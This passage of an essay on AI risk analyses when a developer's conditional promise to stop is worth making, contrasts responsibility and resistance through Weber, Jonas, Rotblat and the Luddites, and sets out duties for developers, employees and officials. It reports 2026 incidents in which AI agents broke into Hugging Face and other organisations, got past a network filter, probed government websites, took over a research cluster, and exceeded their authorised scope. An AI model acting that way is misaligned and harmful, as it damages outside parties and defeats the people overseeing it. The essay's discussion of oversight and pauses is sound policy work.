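If the only choices were to proceed or stop, someone who put the danger at 3% would want to proceed and someone who put it at 40% would want to stop. But both prefer a commitment to proceed unless signs of danger appear, so they can act without settling their disagreement about the risk, as long as they agree on what those signs are. Anyone who put the danger at 50% would still want to stop immediately.

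The cautious rules are less favourable to the commitment. Under maximin, stopping is the best option because its worst result, 0, is the highest. Under minimax regret, stopping and the commitment tie, since each could turn out 100 worse than the best alternative.

The result also depends on counting the harm to everybody. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, so that proceeding is worth +100 or −100 to the company. If it bears the full loss from stopping, the commitment is worth +80 or −100 in the same two cases. The company then does better without the commitment in the first case and equally well in the second, so it has no self-interested reason to commit, whatever it believes about the danger. A commitment that is best for the world may therefore need outside pressure.

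So far the example has assumed that the developer always stops in time. If the promised stop fails half the time, the result with a dangerous system is the average of −100 and −1,000, which is −550. The expected value of the commitment becomes 80 − 630p, and it is the best option only when p is between about 4% and 13%. The range shrinks quickly as the promise becomes less reliable:

| How often the promised stop works | Chances of danger for which the commitment is best |
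|---|---|
| 100% | 2% to 44% |
| 90% | 2% to 30% |
| 75% | 3% to 20% |
| 50% | 4% to 13% |
| 25% | 8% to 9% |

If the stop works less than about 22% of the time, the commitment is never the best option. It may even do harm by persuading people not to insist on stopping when they otherwise would have.

The reliability of a commitment matters more as the possible disaster gets worse. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, a perfectly reliable commitment would be best for any risk between about 0.2% and 44%, while one that failed half the time would be best only between about 0.4% and 1.6%. These payoffs are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But the example shows why people who fear extinction are reluctant to accept a company's promise to stop, even when they would accept a promise they could rely on.

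### What makes a conditional commitment reliable

A stop prevents harm only if the danger becomes visible before the damage is done, somebody notices it, the person in charge orders the stop, and the stop lasts until the problem is solved. If each of these has an 85% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the commitment works about 52% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% would increase the total to about 81% and make the commitment the best option for risks between about 3% and 23%.

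The trigger therefore has to be observable early. A score on a named test, or an event such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission, is a better trigger than "if the model becomes dangerous", which is poor because people can argue about whether it has happened. Even a clear trigger is useless if nobody is watching for it, as OpenAI's slow discovery of its agents' attack on Hugging Face showed. Xavier proposes stricter controls that take effect automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear, with a review of the arrangements every three or six months. His framework is untested, but regular review would help keep the triggers up to date.

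A named person or body must also have the duty to decide. Otherwise each manager can call for another test or assume that someone else will act. The rule should set a deadline and a default that applies if the decider does nothing. The safest default is to stop work, because then delay doesn't favour the people who want to continue. The rule should also specify who can restart the work and on what evidence.

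An outside check is necessary because the developer has a reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour. The checker must see the raw results and be able to report a breach without the company's permission. METR's review of Anthropic and the audits under the White House accord may improve safety inside a company, but neither would let the public confirm that a company had stopped as promised.

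Finally, the developer must face a penalty for breaking the promise. It may sincerely intend to stop and then change its mind when the trigger appears, because it thinks the alarm is probably false. In the example, suppose it now thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, and that it would lose 100 by stopping. Even if it counts the harm to everyone, continuing has an expected value of −10, so breaking the promise looks better by 90. Only an expected penalty above 90 would make it stop. Without a penalty, it would keep its promise only if it thought the chance of danger was above about 18%.

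The penalty can be a fine, or the loss of a licence or of money held by a third party. It has to apply to withdrawing the promise as well as to breaking it. Otherwise, a company can still cancel its commitment when the race gets close, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. California's SB 53 leaves the same gap, which a notice period would narrow. If a weaker trigger took effect only six months after the company announced it, the company could not escape its commitment by changing the rule on the day of an alarm.

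## Responsibility and resistance as principled stances

A penalty can make a developer keep its promise to stop, but it does not settle whether anyone should be building the technology at all. People who fear advanced AI have two principled stances on that question, responsibility and resistance. Responsibility means staying engaged with a technology while answering for its foreseeable consequences and setting limits in advance. Resistance means refusing on principle to build, use or accept it, or organising to stop it. A safety researcher at a frontier developer and a protester outside its office may agree about the danger, yet each may think the other is making it worse.

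### Weber's two ethics

The sociologist Max Weber gave the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, published in 1919, to students in Munich soon after Germany's defeat in the First World War. He told them that people who try to act ethically can follow either of two opposed maxims. Under an ethic of conviction, which some translators call an ethic of ultimate ends, a person does what is right and leaves the results to God. Under an ethic of responsibility, a person has to answer for the results they could have foreseen.

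Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a trade unionist who wants workers to take over industry by direct action. He is unmoved when opponents show him that his protest will strengthen reactionaries and leave his own class worse off. If harm follows, he blames the world, other people's stupidity or God's will. The responsible person expects others to have ordinary human faults, so he can't excuse a failed plan by saying it would have worked if everyone had behaved better. A developer that forbids misuse of its model can foresee that some users will ignore the rule, just as a campaigner who persuades only the most careful company to stop can foresee that its rivals may carry on.

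Weber did not equate conviction with irresponsibility, or responsibility with a lack of principles. But he thought that good ends sometimes require dangerous means, and that no ethical theory could determine when the ends justified them. To be consistent, a person of conviction should reject all such means, but Weber observed that people who preach love against violence often end up calling for one last act of violence to end all violence. He compared them to officers who told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. A developer who argues that winning one more round of the race will buy time for safety is making the same kind of promise, even if it sounds realistic.

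Weber preferred responsibility, and he suspected that nine in ten of the conviction politicians around him were windbags. But he was most moved by a mature person who feels the weight of consequences and still reaches the point of saying, "Here I stand; I can do no other," words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther. He concluded that the two ethics supplement each other and that a person fit for politics needs both. His account of responsibility therefore includes refusal, although he gives no rule for recognising when to refuse.

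Many of Weber's commentators have resolved this tension by putting responsibility first. The sociologist Pellizzoni (2018), in *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable*, objects that an ethic of responsibility works only where people can foresee consequences, and that following a principle makes more sense the less reliably they can assess an action's results. This is a good argument for resisting superintelligence, because if nobody can estimate the chance that such a system would escape control, a promise to answer for foreseeable consequences covers very little.

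The argument has limits because ignorance about AI isn't total. A developer may have no idea what a superintelligence would do, but it can foresee that nobody will be able to recall published weights and that competitors will respond to its next release. Ignorance also doesn't determine which principle to follow. "Never build what you can't control" and "relieve suffering when you can" are both respectable principles, but they may lead to opposite decisions about the same system.

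### Jonas and the worst forecast

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) tried to extend responsibility to consequences that are remote and hard to predict. He argued that traditional ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. Nobody blamed a person for the distant effects of a well-meant and well-considered act, because human power had a short reach. Modern technology has effects that cover the planet, last for generations and can't be undone. They also accumulate, so people later have to act in conditions nobody has faced before.

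Immanuel Kant tested a moral rule by asking whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone follow it. Jonas saw that this test doesn't protect the future, because a generation could, without contradiction, choose to enjoy itself even if doing so ended the human race. He therefore proposed a further imperative, that the effects of our actions should be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", though he admitted that logic alone could not prove it.

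The imperative brings a duty to investigate consequences, and Jonas thought that people's knowledge of them should match their power to cause them. Since prediction always lags behind technical skill, people will fall short of this, and they must then recognise their ignorance and restrain themselves accordingly. A developer that trained a system without investigating its dangers could not later excuse itself by saying that nobody had known.

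The word "genuine" also matters, because humanity could survive in comfort and still fail Jonas's test. Jonas worried about drugs and electrodes that might one day make pupils attentive or citizens peaceful. He argued that people lose some of the dignity of being responsible for themselves each time they use an impersonal mechanism in place of a human way of dealing with a human problem. The same concern applies to a court or a school that hands its judgements to an AI model, though Jonas was not writing about AI.

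In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas added the rule that, when in doubt, people should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Nathan Dinneen's *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, 2014). Jonas thought that people recognise what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so imagining a disaster helps them discover what they value. Fear for people born centuries from now does not come naturally, because we will not share their fate, so Jonas considered it a duty to cultivate it. He also held that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essential character of humanity as a whole.

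Jonas's rule partly avoids the strong precautionary principle's problem of forbidding every option, because it gives absolute protection only to humanity itself. A cure that arrives ten years late is a terrible loss, but it doesn't end the human race. Taken literally, though, even this narrower rule can forbid everything. Suppose that training a system carries a 2% chance of extinction, while waiting for a year carries the 0.1% chance from other causes that Carlsmith assumes. Both options risk extinction, so the rule forbids both. It can guide the decision only if people compare the two risks. They would then choose to wait, but the rule would no longer be an absolute prohibition.

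Jonas also defended people whose warnings seem to have been wrong. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he says that people prophesy doom to avert it, and that it would be deeply unjust to mock them when things turn out well. This is fair to people whose warnings helped avert disaster, but a false alarm looks the same afterwards, so people who act on the worst forecast should also look for evidence that could show it to be wrong.

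Jonas's politics are more troubling. He doubted whether liberal democracies would accept the necessary sacrifices, and he considered whether a benevolent tyranny or a "noble lie" might be needed to save the environment. According to Dinneen, the scholar Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds this self-contradictory, because it would impose by force a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom. Dinneen replies that these passages are warnings, meant to frighten readers into changing voluntarily before coercion becomes the only choice. Dinneen may be right about what Jonas intended, but a government that wanted emergency powers over AI could still quote these passages to justify them.

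### The Pope's call to "disarm" AI

Pope Leo XIV has brought the language of responsibility to a much larger audience. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a formal letter of papal teaching on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. That earlier letter defended private property and workers' right to form associations, and it set out duties for employers and the state. It did not condemn factories or leave wages entirely to the market.

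The new encyclical presents AI as a shared responsibility and calls for people to "disarm" it. A country that disarms gives up something it could have kept, so the call asks people to refuse some of what the technology offers. But rival countries usually disarm by agreement, because each is afraid of doing it alone. The word therefore fits joint restraint better than a personal boycott, and joint restraint raises the same verification problem as the Baruch Plan.

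Sharing responsibility for AI also has a weakness, because each company and government can wait for the others to act. *Rerum Novarum* offers a partial remedy, since it gave employers different duties from workers or the state. A pope can influence what believers are willing to build and vote for, but he can't fine a developer or inspect a data centre. His teaching therefore mainly affects legitimacy, and it would need laws or agreements behind it to restrain a company that didn't care what he thought.

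### What the Luddites and today's refusers reject

The original Luddites, English textile workers who took that name between 1811 and 1816, had used machines all their working lives, though people now often use the word for someone who dislikes machines. In Nottinghamshire, framework knitters broke the frames of employers who cut wages, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings, and often spared those of other employers. In Yorkshire, skilled men who finished woollen cloth attacked the machines that were replacing them. Textile workers had first asked Parliament to enforce the old laws that protected their trades, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the laws on wool. Most of the workers could not vote, and trade unions were illegal.

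The Luddites fought mainly over who would set the terms for using machines and who would gain from them. They lost. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the courts hanged some of the men and transported others to Australia. A few employers raised wages for a time, but the machines stayed. Their history supports resistance as a last resort for people whom nobody consults, though it also shows how much they may suffer for it.

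Some people who refuse AI today similarly object to its terms. Illustrators complain that developers trained models on their work without permission or payment and then sold a cheap substitute for it. A licence and a fair fee might satisfy many of them. Better terms would not resolve other objections. Some writing teachers won't use chatbots because they believe students learn to think by struggling with their own sentences. If they are right, a better chatbot makes the problem worse, since it removes more of the struggle. Their worry is close to Jonas's fear about impersonal mechanisms.

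Campaigners against superintelligence object to building it at all, whoever does so and however fairly they share the profits. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is the most detailed plan for collectively refusing to build it. Individuals have also acted alone. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. His fast was very unlikely to change the company's plans, but Weber would have recognised it as an act of conviction, whose value lies in the example it sets. Pellizzoni adds that even an apparently pointless act of witness may help bring about change in ways nobody can trace.

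Abstaining as a customer has the same limitation. Cancelling a $20 monthly subscription costs the developer $240 a year. If a million people cancelled, a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion would lose $240 million, or 0.6% of its turnover. Private abstention may be a good way to keep one's own skills or conscience intact, but it puts pressure on a developer only if it spreads very widely or persuades people who have more power.

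Refusers also criticise people who try to make AI safer by working with developers, because an outside evaluator, an ethics board or a religious adviser can make a dangerous project look supervised, which makes the public more willing to tolerate it. Anthropic, for example, can point out that independent experts from METR examined its research, even though Anthropic made redactions.

This criticism succeeds when an evaluator adds more risk by reassuring the public than it removes by preventing disasters. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of training a dangerous system, which would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is 5%. If hiring an evaluator reassures the public and so raises the chance of training to 55%, then to reduce the overall risk, the evaluator must prevent more than about 9% of the disasters that would otherwise follow. If the chance of training rises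 to 75%, it must prevent more than a third of them.

An evaluator that can delay a training run might well meet that standard, but one that can only give the board confidential advice probably won't. METR was somewhere between the two, because it could not stop Anthropic but could and did disclose the redactions, which let outsiders discount the reassurance. People who engage with a developer legitimise its work least when they are free to say publicly that they are dissatisfied, and do so.

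### Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, while his wife and family were still in occupied Poland. According to Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, he joined in 1944 because he was convinced that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

That reason soon began to weaken. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the Soviets were being betrayed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Towards the end of the year, when it became evident that the Germans had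 abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he wanted to know why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others accepted that a bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its further use once the war was over. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

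Scientists who planned to join the debate after the first test, on 16 July 1945, had only 21 days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Scientists in Chicago argued in June for demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city, but they did not succeed either. Staying gave scientists access to information, but it gave most of them little influence over the decision to use the bomb.

Leaving had almost no immediate effect. The intelligence chief at the Los Alamos laboratory, where Rotblat worked, produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the reported conversations were made up, though he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe. Officials let him go but forbade him to tell anyone why, so his cover story was that he was worried about his wife. He sailed for Britain on Christmas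 Eve 1944, and the work continued without him. In *Retrospective*, the physicist John Holdren describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed.

Rotblat's refusal was nevertheless the responsible act. He had a reason for doing dangerous work, noticed when it no longer applied, and stopped even though the project had acquired new purposes. Under an ethic of pure conviction, he might never have joined, even though it was reasonable at the time to fear a German bomb. He could have accepted each new purpose as it came along if he had held a looser idea of responsibility. His decision to leave would have been much harder to defend if Germany had still been close to building a bomb in late 1944.

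Rotblat also continued to take responsibility for what he had helped to begin. He moved into medical physics so that he could decide how others applied his research. He organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the benefits and dangers of nuclear energy to the British public, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Yet he did not present himself as morally pure. Forty years after leaving, he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

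### Whether people must choose between the two

Rotblat's case suggests that responsibility is a way of deciding what to do, and that resistance is one decision a person may reach. The two conflict only when someone refuses or stays regardless of the consequences.

But in practice "responsibility" often means staying, and critics of AI companies have good reason to distrust it. Almost anyone inside a harmful project can claim to be making it less harmful. The claim is hard to disprove because nobody can observe what would have happened without that person. It is especially attractive when the job is interesting and well paid. Some of Rotblat's colleagues postponed their objections until after the test and others until after the war, and at each stage waiting a little longer seemed reasonable.

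People who want to avoid this kind of complicity can ask themselves what event would make them leave, and whether it has already happened. Those who can't think of any such event aren't weighing consequences, even if they say they are. The question distinguishes people who stay for a reason that could fail from those who would find a reason to stay in any circumstances, but it doesn't prove that everyone inside a frontier developer is complicit.

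Appeals to responsibility can also shift the burden onto people who have little power. Companies may tell users to check a chatbot's answers, or workers to prepare for a changing labour market, while keeping the important decisions for themselves. Neither Weber nor Jonas supports this. Weber was describing people who hold power over others. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small in scale to affect humanity's survival. A chief executive who can delay a training run should answer for the decision to go ahead. A nurse whose hospital buys an AI system may have a duty to report its mistakes, but she isn't to blame for the race between developers.

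Jonas's line between public and private is a little too sharp for AI. Irving lists fewer than ten people who could slow development if they agreed to, and several of them run private companies. Their personal decisions can have effects that Jonas expected only from governments. People with no individual influence may also gain some by refusing together, as the Luddites tried to do.

The case for staying engaged often rests on the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway. That belief can help produce the race it predicts, and people can keep acting on it after the evidence for it has gone. Fear of a German bomb was a good reason to begin the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after the German one had ended. American developers now say similar things about China. They may be right, but people can investigate how far ahead a rival is and how fast it is moving, and anyone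 who relies on a rival's progress to justify dangerous work has a duty to keep checking it.

Refusing to take part can leave decisions to less careful people. On a nine-member safety committee that decides by majority vote, if five members favour caution and one of them resigns in protest, the rest are tied four to four and the company may go ahead. If only two favour caution, their resignation would not change the outcome and may alert the public. The value of staying therefore depends on whether careful people are close to winning. They are better placed than outsiders to judge this, but also more likely to exaggerate it.

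Weber thought that anyone who declines to resist evil by force shares responsibility if evil wins. He mentions the Quakers of Pennsylvania, who had tried to run a colony without using violence against outsiders. They could not fight in the American War of Independence, even though he thought its ideals were theirs. Refusing to use AI also has harmful consequences, though less dramatic ones. A hospital that rejects a reliable diagnostic system may miss cancers, and a security team that won't use a model to look for flaws may leave them for an attacker to find. Any standard that holds developers responsible for the foreseeable results of building AI also applies to campaigners who prevent it.

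Some resisters would reply that certain acts are wrong whatever other people do. A doctor may refuse to take part in torture even if a crueller doctor will replace her. Arguments about consequences can't refute that principle, because it doesn't depend on them. It is a good reason to refuse to take part oneself, but a weaker reason to stop others, since a ban also affects patients and workers who never accepted the principle. Someone who campaigns for a ban therefore also needs an argument about consequences.

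### What responsibility has to include

Responsibility commits a developer to very little unless it includes foresight, which takes more than good intentions about safety. Before a training run or a release, developers should write down the worst plausible result and the first signs of it. Jonas's attention to bad forecasts is useful even to those who reject his rule of always giving them priority. Weber would add that the forecast has to allow for ordinary human faults. A plan that works only if every user obeys the rules and every competitor follows a good example leaves out foreseeable consequences. When the results really are unforeseeable, developers should say so and prefer steps they can reverse.

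People who exercise foresight must also answer to others. Weber's account has a gap here, since his ideal politician feels responsible "with heart and soul" but mostly judges his own performance. The head of an AI company may feel deeply responsible for a decision and still make a terrible one. Those who bear the risk, or somebody acting for them, must be able to see the evidence, question the decision and penalize carelessness. The order that silenced Rotblat prevented this by keeping his reasons from colleagues who might have agreed with them. A noble lie about AI would likewise keep the public from seeing the evidence and questioning decisions.

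People have to set their limits in advance, because they are bad at setting them under pressure. Weber's mature politician discovers his limit when he reaches it, but many people who reach theirs move it. Rotblat had a limit from the beginning, which was that he would work on the bomb only to deter Hitler, and he held himself to it. Few people are that strict, and investors and competitors press companies to be less so. Anthropic's former pledge to pause was a limit stated in advance, but the company was accountable to nobody else for keeping it. Campaigners should set limits too, by saying what evidence would persuade them to lift a ban, as Scher and colleagues partly do in their treaty.

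## What responsible action consists of in each position

What responsible people can do about frontier AI depends on which decisions they control. A chief executive can stop a training run, while an engineer can object to it or resign. A senator can make the company explain the run under oath. A customer can do almost nothing about it, but may influence the rules for later ones.

### Developers

Before it trains a model, a developer should set limits on both what the model can do and how it behaves. A limit on capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, can take effect before any harm occurs. A limit on behaviour is usually clearer but takes effect only after something has gone wrong.

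A developer's managers should discuss what a limit means before a model reaches it. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders describes a failure to specify this early on at OpenAI, where he spent three years on teams trying to make advanced AI safe. The company was drafting a framework that graded dangers up to a level called Critical, and the first draft did not specify whether it would release a model it knew to be Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and the company promised not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk.

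In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later OpenAI began to release it, keeping the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI responded to reaching the limit by restricting the model instead of stopping. That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI both wrote the limit and judged whether the restrictions were good enough.

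Outside evaluators are the remedy for this if the developer lets them in early enough to examine the training as well as the finished model. The company must also decide whether they can publish without its permission, which METR could not fully do at Anthropic. Saunders would want at least some people without a conflict of interest involved in any high-risk decision. He doubts that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, so a company's own safety staff should not make the final decision. Outside evaluation is probably failing if the evaluators have never delayed anything, or if they can't tell what the company has withheld. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants Congress to ask developers whether they have left any safety tests unpublished because the results were too embarrassing,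 a question that an evaluator with full access could answer without a hearing.

When something goes wrong, the developer may have to disclose it before fully understanding the cause. The people whose systems a model has entered need to know immediately, and officials soon afterwards, even though an early account may contain mistakes. The public version can leave out details that would help an attacker. The developer has disclosed too late if somebody else announces the incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. Disclosure can also be incomplete. Wiblin complains that OpenAI still hasn't told the full story of how a swarm of agents took over one of its research clusters.

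### The pauses of 2026

The hardest duty is to stop when a model reaches a limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In August, after finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training on practice tasks) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

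OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

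| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | A few weeks of progress |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and external cyber evaluations | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the environments | Slower work on some skills |
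| OpenAI: work with tools on its most capable models | An agent that got past a network filter, or the probing of government sites | Until OpenAI was confident of additional safeguards | Delay to most work on agents |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within its authorised scope | No new date reported | Sales of a new flagship model |

None of this visibly hurt sales. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Other reports in August had put it above $40 billion. Shelving a model probably costs far more than briefly pausing training. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $580 million at the revenue Axios reported. OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is therefore the best evidence from 2026 that a developer will sometimes stop when stopping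 is expensive, though the same fault might have cost OpenAI more if customers had discovered it.

Outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word for the rest. A customer can see that a model hasn't gone on sale, but not whether its developer is still training it or using it for research. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which is a different task from confirming that training has stopped.

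Rivals followed only in part. Anthropic's August pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but each company was responding to its own failures. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He had expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry shared safety standards.

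A developer that stops also needs a rule for starting again. Saunders ranks the evidence it might offer. Mathematical proof would be best, but he considers it impossible for AI. A safety argument that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, ranks near the top. Further down, the model has behaved dangerously, but the developer understands why and has fixed the cause in a way that prevents similar problems. A patch that stops only the behaviour someone noticed ranks lower still, and Saunders considers it unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic. Blocking the route that OpenAI's agent took through the filter would be such a patch, because another agent might look for another route. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence in additional safeguards, which left it free to accept either kind of repair. A pause has failed if it ends because a date has arrived, or if the developer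 can't explain what it learned while work was stopped.

### Whether to join or stay: the replaceability argument

People who take or keep jobs at frontier developers often argue that somebody else would do the work anyway. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal to staff to quit, makes the usual case that a replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable but would care far less about the danger. The commenter concludes that it's better to stay and be ready for the day when many employees press their bosses for a pause.

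Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an engineer would do 10 units of safety work and 10 units of work that makes models more capable. The person who would otherwise have the job would do 4 units of safety work and 9 of capability work. By taking the job, the engineer therefore adds only the difference, 6 units of safety work and 1 of capability work. If the company couldn't otherwise fill the job, the engineer would add the full 10 of each.

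Whether staying helps depends on how much harm a unit of capability does compared with the benefit of a unit of safety. The replaceable engineer helps by staying if the harm from one unit of capability is less than the benefit from 6 units of safety. The irreplaceable engineer helps only if that harm is less than the benefit from one unit of safety. The intermediate cases, where the company might or might not find a replacement, are closer to real life.

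| Chance that the company finds a replacement | Safety added | Capability added | Units of safety per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |

The values in the last column fall quickly as replacement becomes less certain, so an engineer who is sure of being replaceable may greatly underestimate the harm. This excuse is weakest for the most talented people, because companies find them hardest to replace.

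The sum also leaves out what the engineer could do elsewhere. If they could do 8 units of safety work and no capability work for an outside evaluator, leaving would be better than staying, unless the evaluator could have hired somebody almost as good. Todd estimates in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that thousands of people work full-time on reducing the dangers of AI, while more than 100,000 are speeding up its arrival. This suggests that a skilled person may be harder to replace outside the companies than inside them. Saunders also urges researchers to work outside the companies, because if all the talent goes to the developers, nobody else will be able to judge what they are doing.

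It also ignores collective action. Suppose 100 such engineers each estimate that leaving would remove only 1 unit of capability, which adds up to 100 units. If they left together and the company could replace only 40 of them, it would lose 640 units of capability (1,000 minus 40 × 9). It would also lose 840 units of safety, so leaving together is not automatically a good idea, but the effects would be much larger than the individual estimates suggest.

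Other omissions are harder to quantify. Safety work can make a product easier to sell, and the added revenue can fund more capability work. One cautious person in the right meeting may matter more than years of research. Working for a company changes how people think, and a well-paid engineer has a strong reason to overestimate the 6 and underestimate the 1. Critics concerned about complicity would add that an act is still wrong if a replacement would be willing to do it.

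Before accepting a job, a candidate can at least write down what would make them leave, ask who would hear their objections, and read the agreement they would have to sign when they left. If the company refuses to show them the agreement, they have learned something useful about the company.

### Objecting, disclosing and leaving

Once inside, employees need some way to judge whether the company still deserves their work. Saunders offers eight principles for people in a race to build a dangerous technology, which he developed partly by imagining himself on the Manhattan Project:

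1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a risky decision.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. Have a plan for leaving the race.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives.
7. Don't give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
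8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

These principles are stricter than they look. Saunders thinks benefits only 10% larger than the harms wouldn't justify a gamble with other people's lives. Benefits ten times as large as the harms might, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a similar factor. The principles about racing are also easy to check, by asking whether a company has a written plan for leaving the race and whether its managers know how far behind the Chinese developers are or are guessing. Saunders expects a developer that leaves the race to stay in business. It could make its existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

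Employees who find the company ignoring such principles should normally object internally first. The people in charge may have made an honest mistake, and objecting takes little effort. It works best before the company has committed itself. Saunders and his colleagues, for example, changed OpenAI's framework while it was still a draft. But even after the change, the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders's later proposals were not adopted. An objection has failed if managers thank the employee but change neither the decision nor their reasons for it.

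A group's objection is harder to ignore than one person's. Readers of *Do you work at an AI lab?* suggested a strike or a union, though one thought strikers would currently lose their jobs, and another worried that a union might put salaries ahead of survival. An open letter takes less organisation. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared in July 2026, and by mid-September Pachocki and Amodei had both publicly called for a slower pace. The letter may not have persuaded them, because the attack on Hugging Face, also in July, gave them an independent reason.

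If objections fail and the danger is serious, an employee can take the evidence to someone with the power to act. The safest course is to get independent legal advice, separate what they saw from what they infer, and go to an official body before a journalist. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible colleagues. However, it mainly protects staff whose job is to manage safety risks, and it doesn't cover interviews with the press. An employee should leave out of any disclosure anything that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

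Legal protection matters because companies can use money to keep people silent. When Saunders left OpenAI, he received an agreement under which departing staff could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI kept these agreements secret from current employees. As Saunders points out, the company could have fired a dissenting safety adviser and then used such an agreement to stop that person from warning the government. OpenAI began to withdraw the terms only after they became public and people inside and outside the company protested. This is good evidence that disclosure can change a company's conduct, at least when the conduct is embarrassing and easy to correct.

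Leaving is the final step. Saunders lists several signs that it is time to go: managers withhold important information and keep the person out of decisions, nobody corrects bad choices, and nobody can hold the leadership to account. He considers leaving the safest default in that situation. He had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who wanted to stay, but the agreement destroyed his remaining trust.

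A resignation can have a political effect if the person explains it. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin thinks Coxon's departure and the attacks on Hugging Face did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. This is an informed opinion, since Wiblin campaigns for such action and nobody can separate the effect of the resignation from that of the attacks. But resignations also remove critics from inside the company. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of those who argued against releasing Critical models have left OpenAI, so there may be nobody to make that argument next time.

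### Officials and legislators

Officials should start with measures that are useful under most forecasts. Todd looks for steps that people who disagree about pausing, racing or publishing models could all accept. Three of these steps have a natural order, because an official needs first to learn of a danger, then to prevent it from spreading, and then to understand it well enough to respond.

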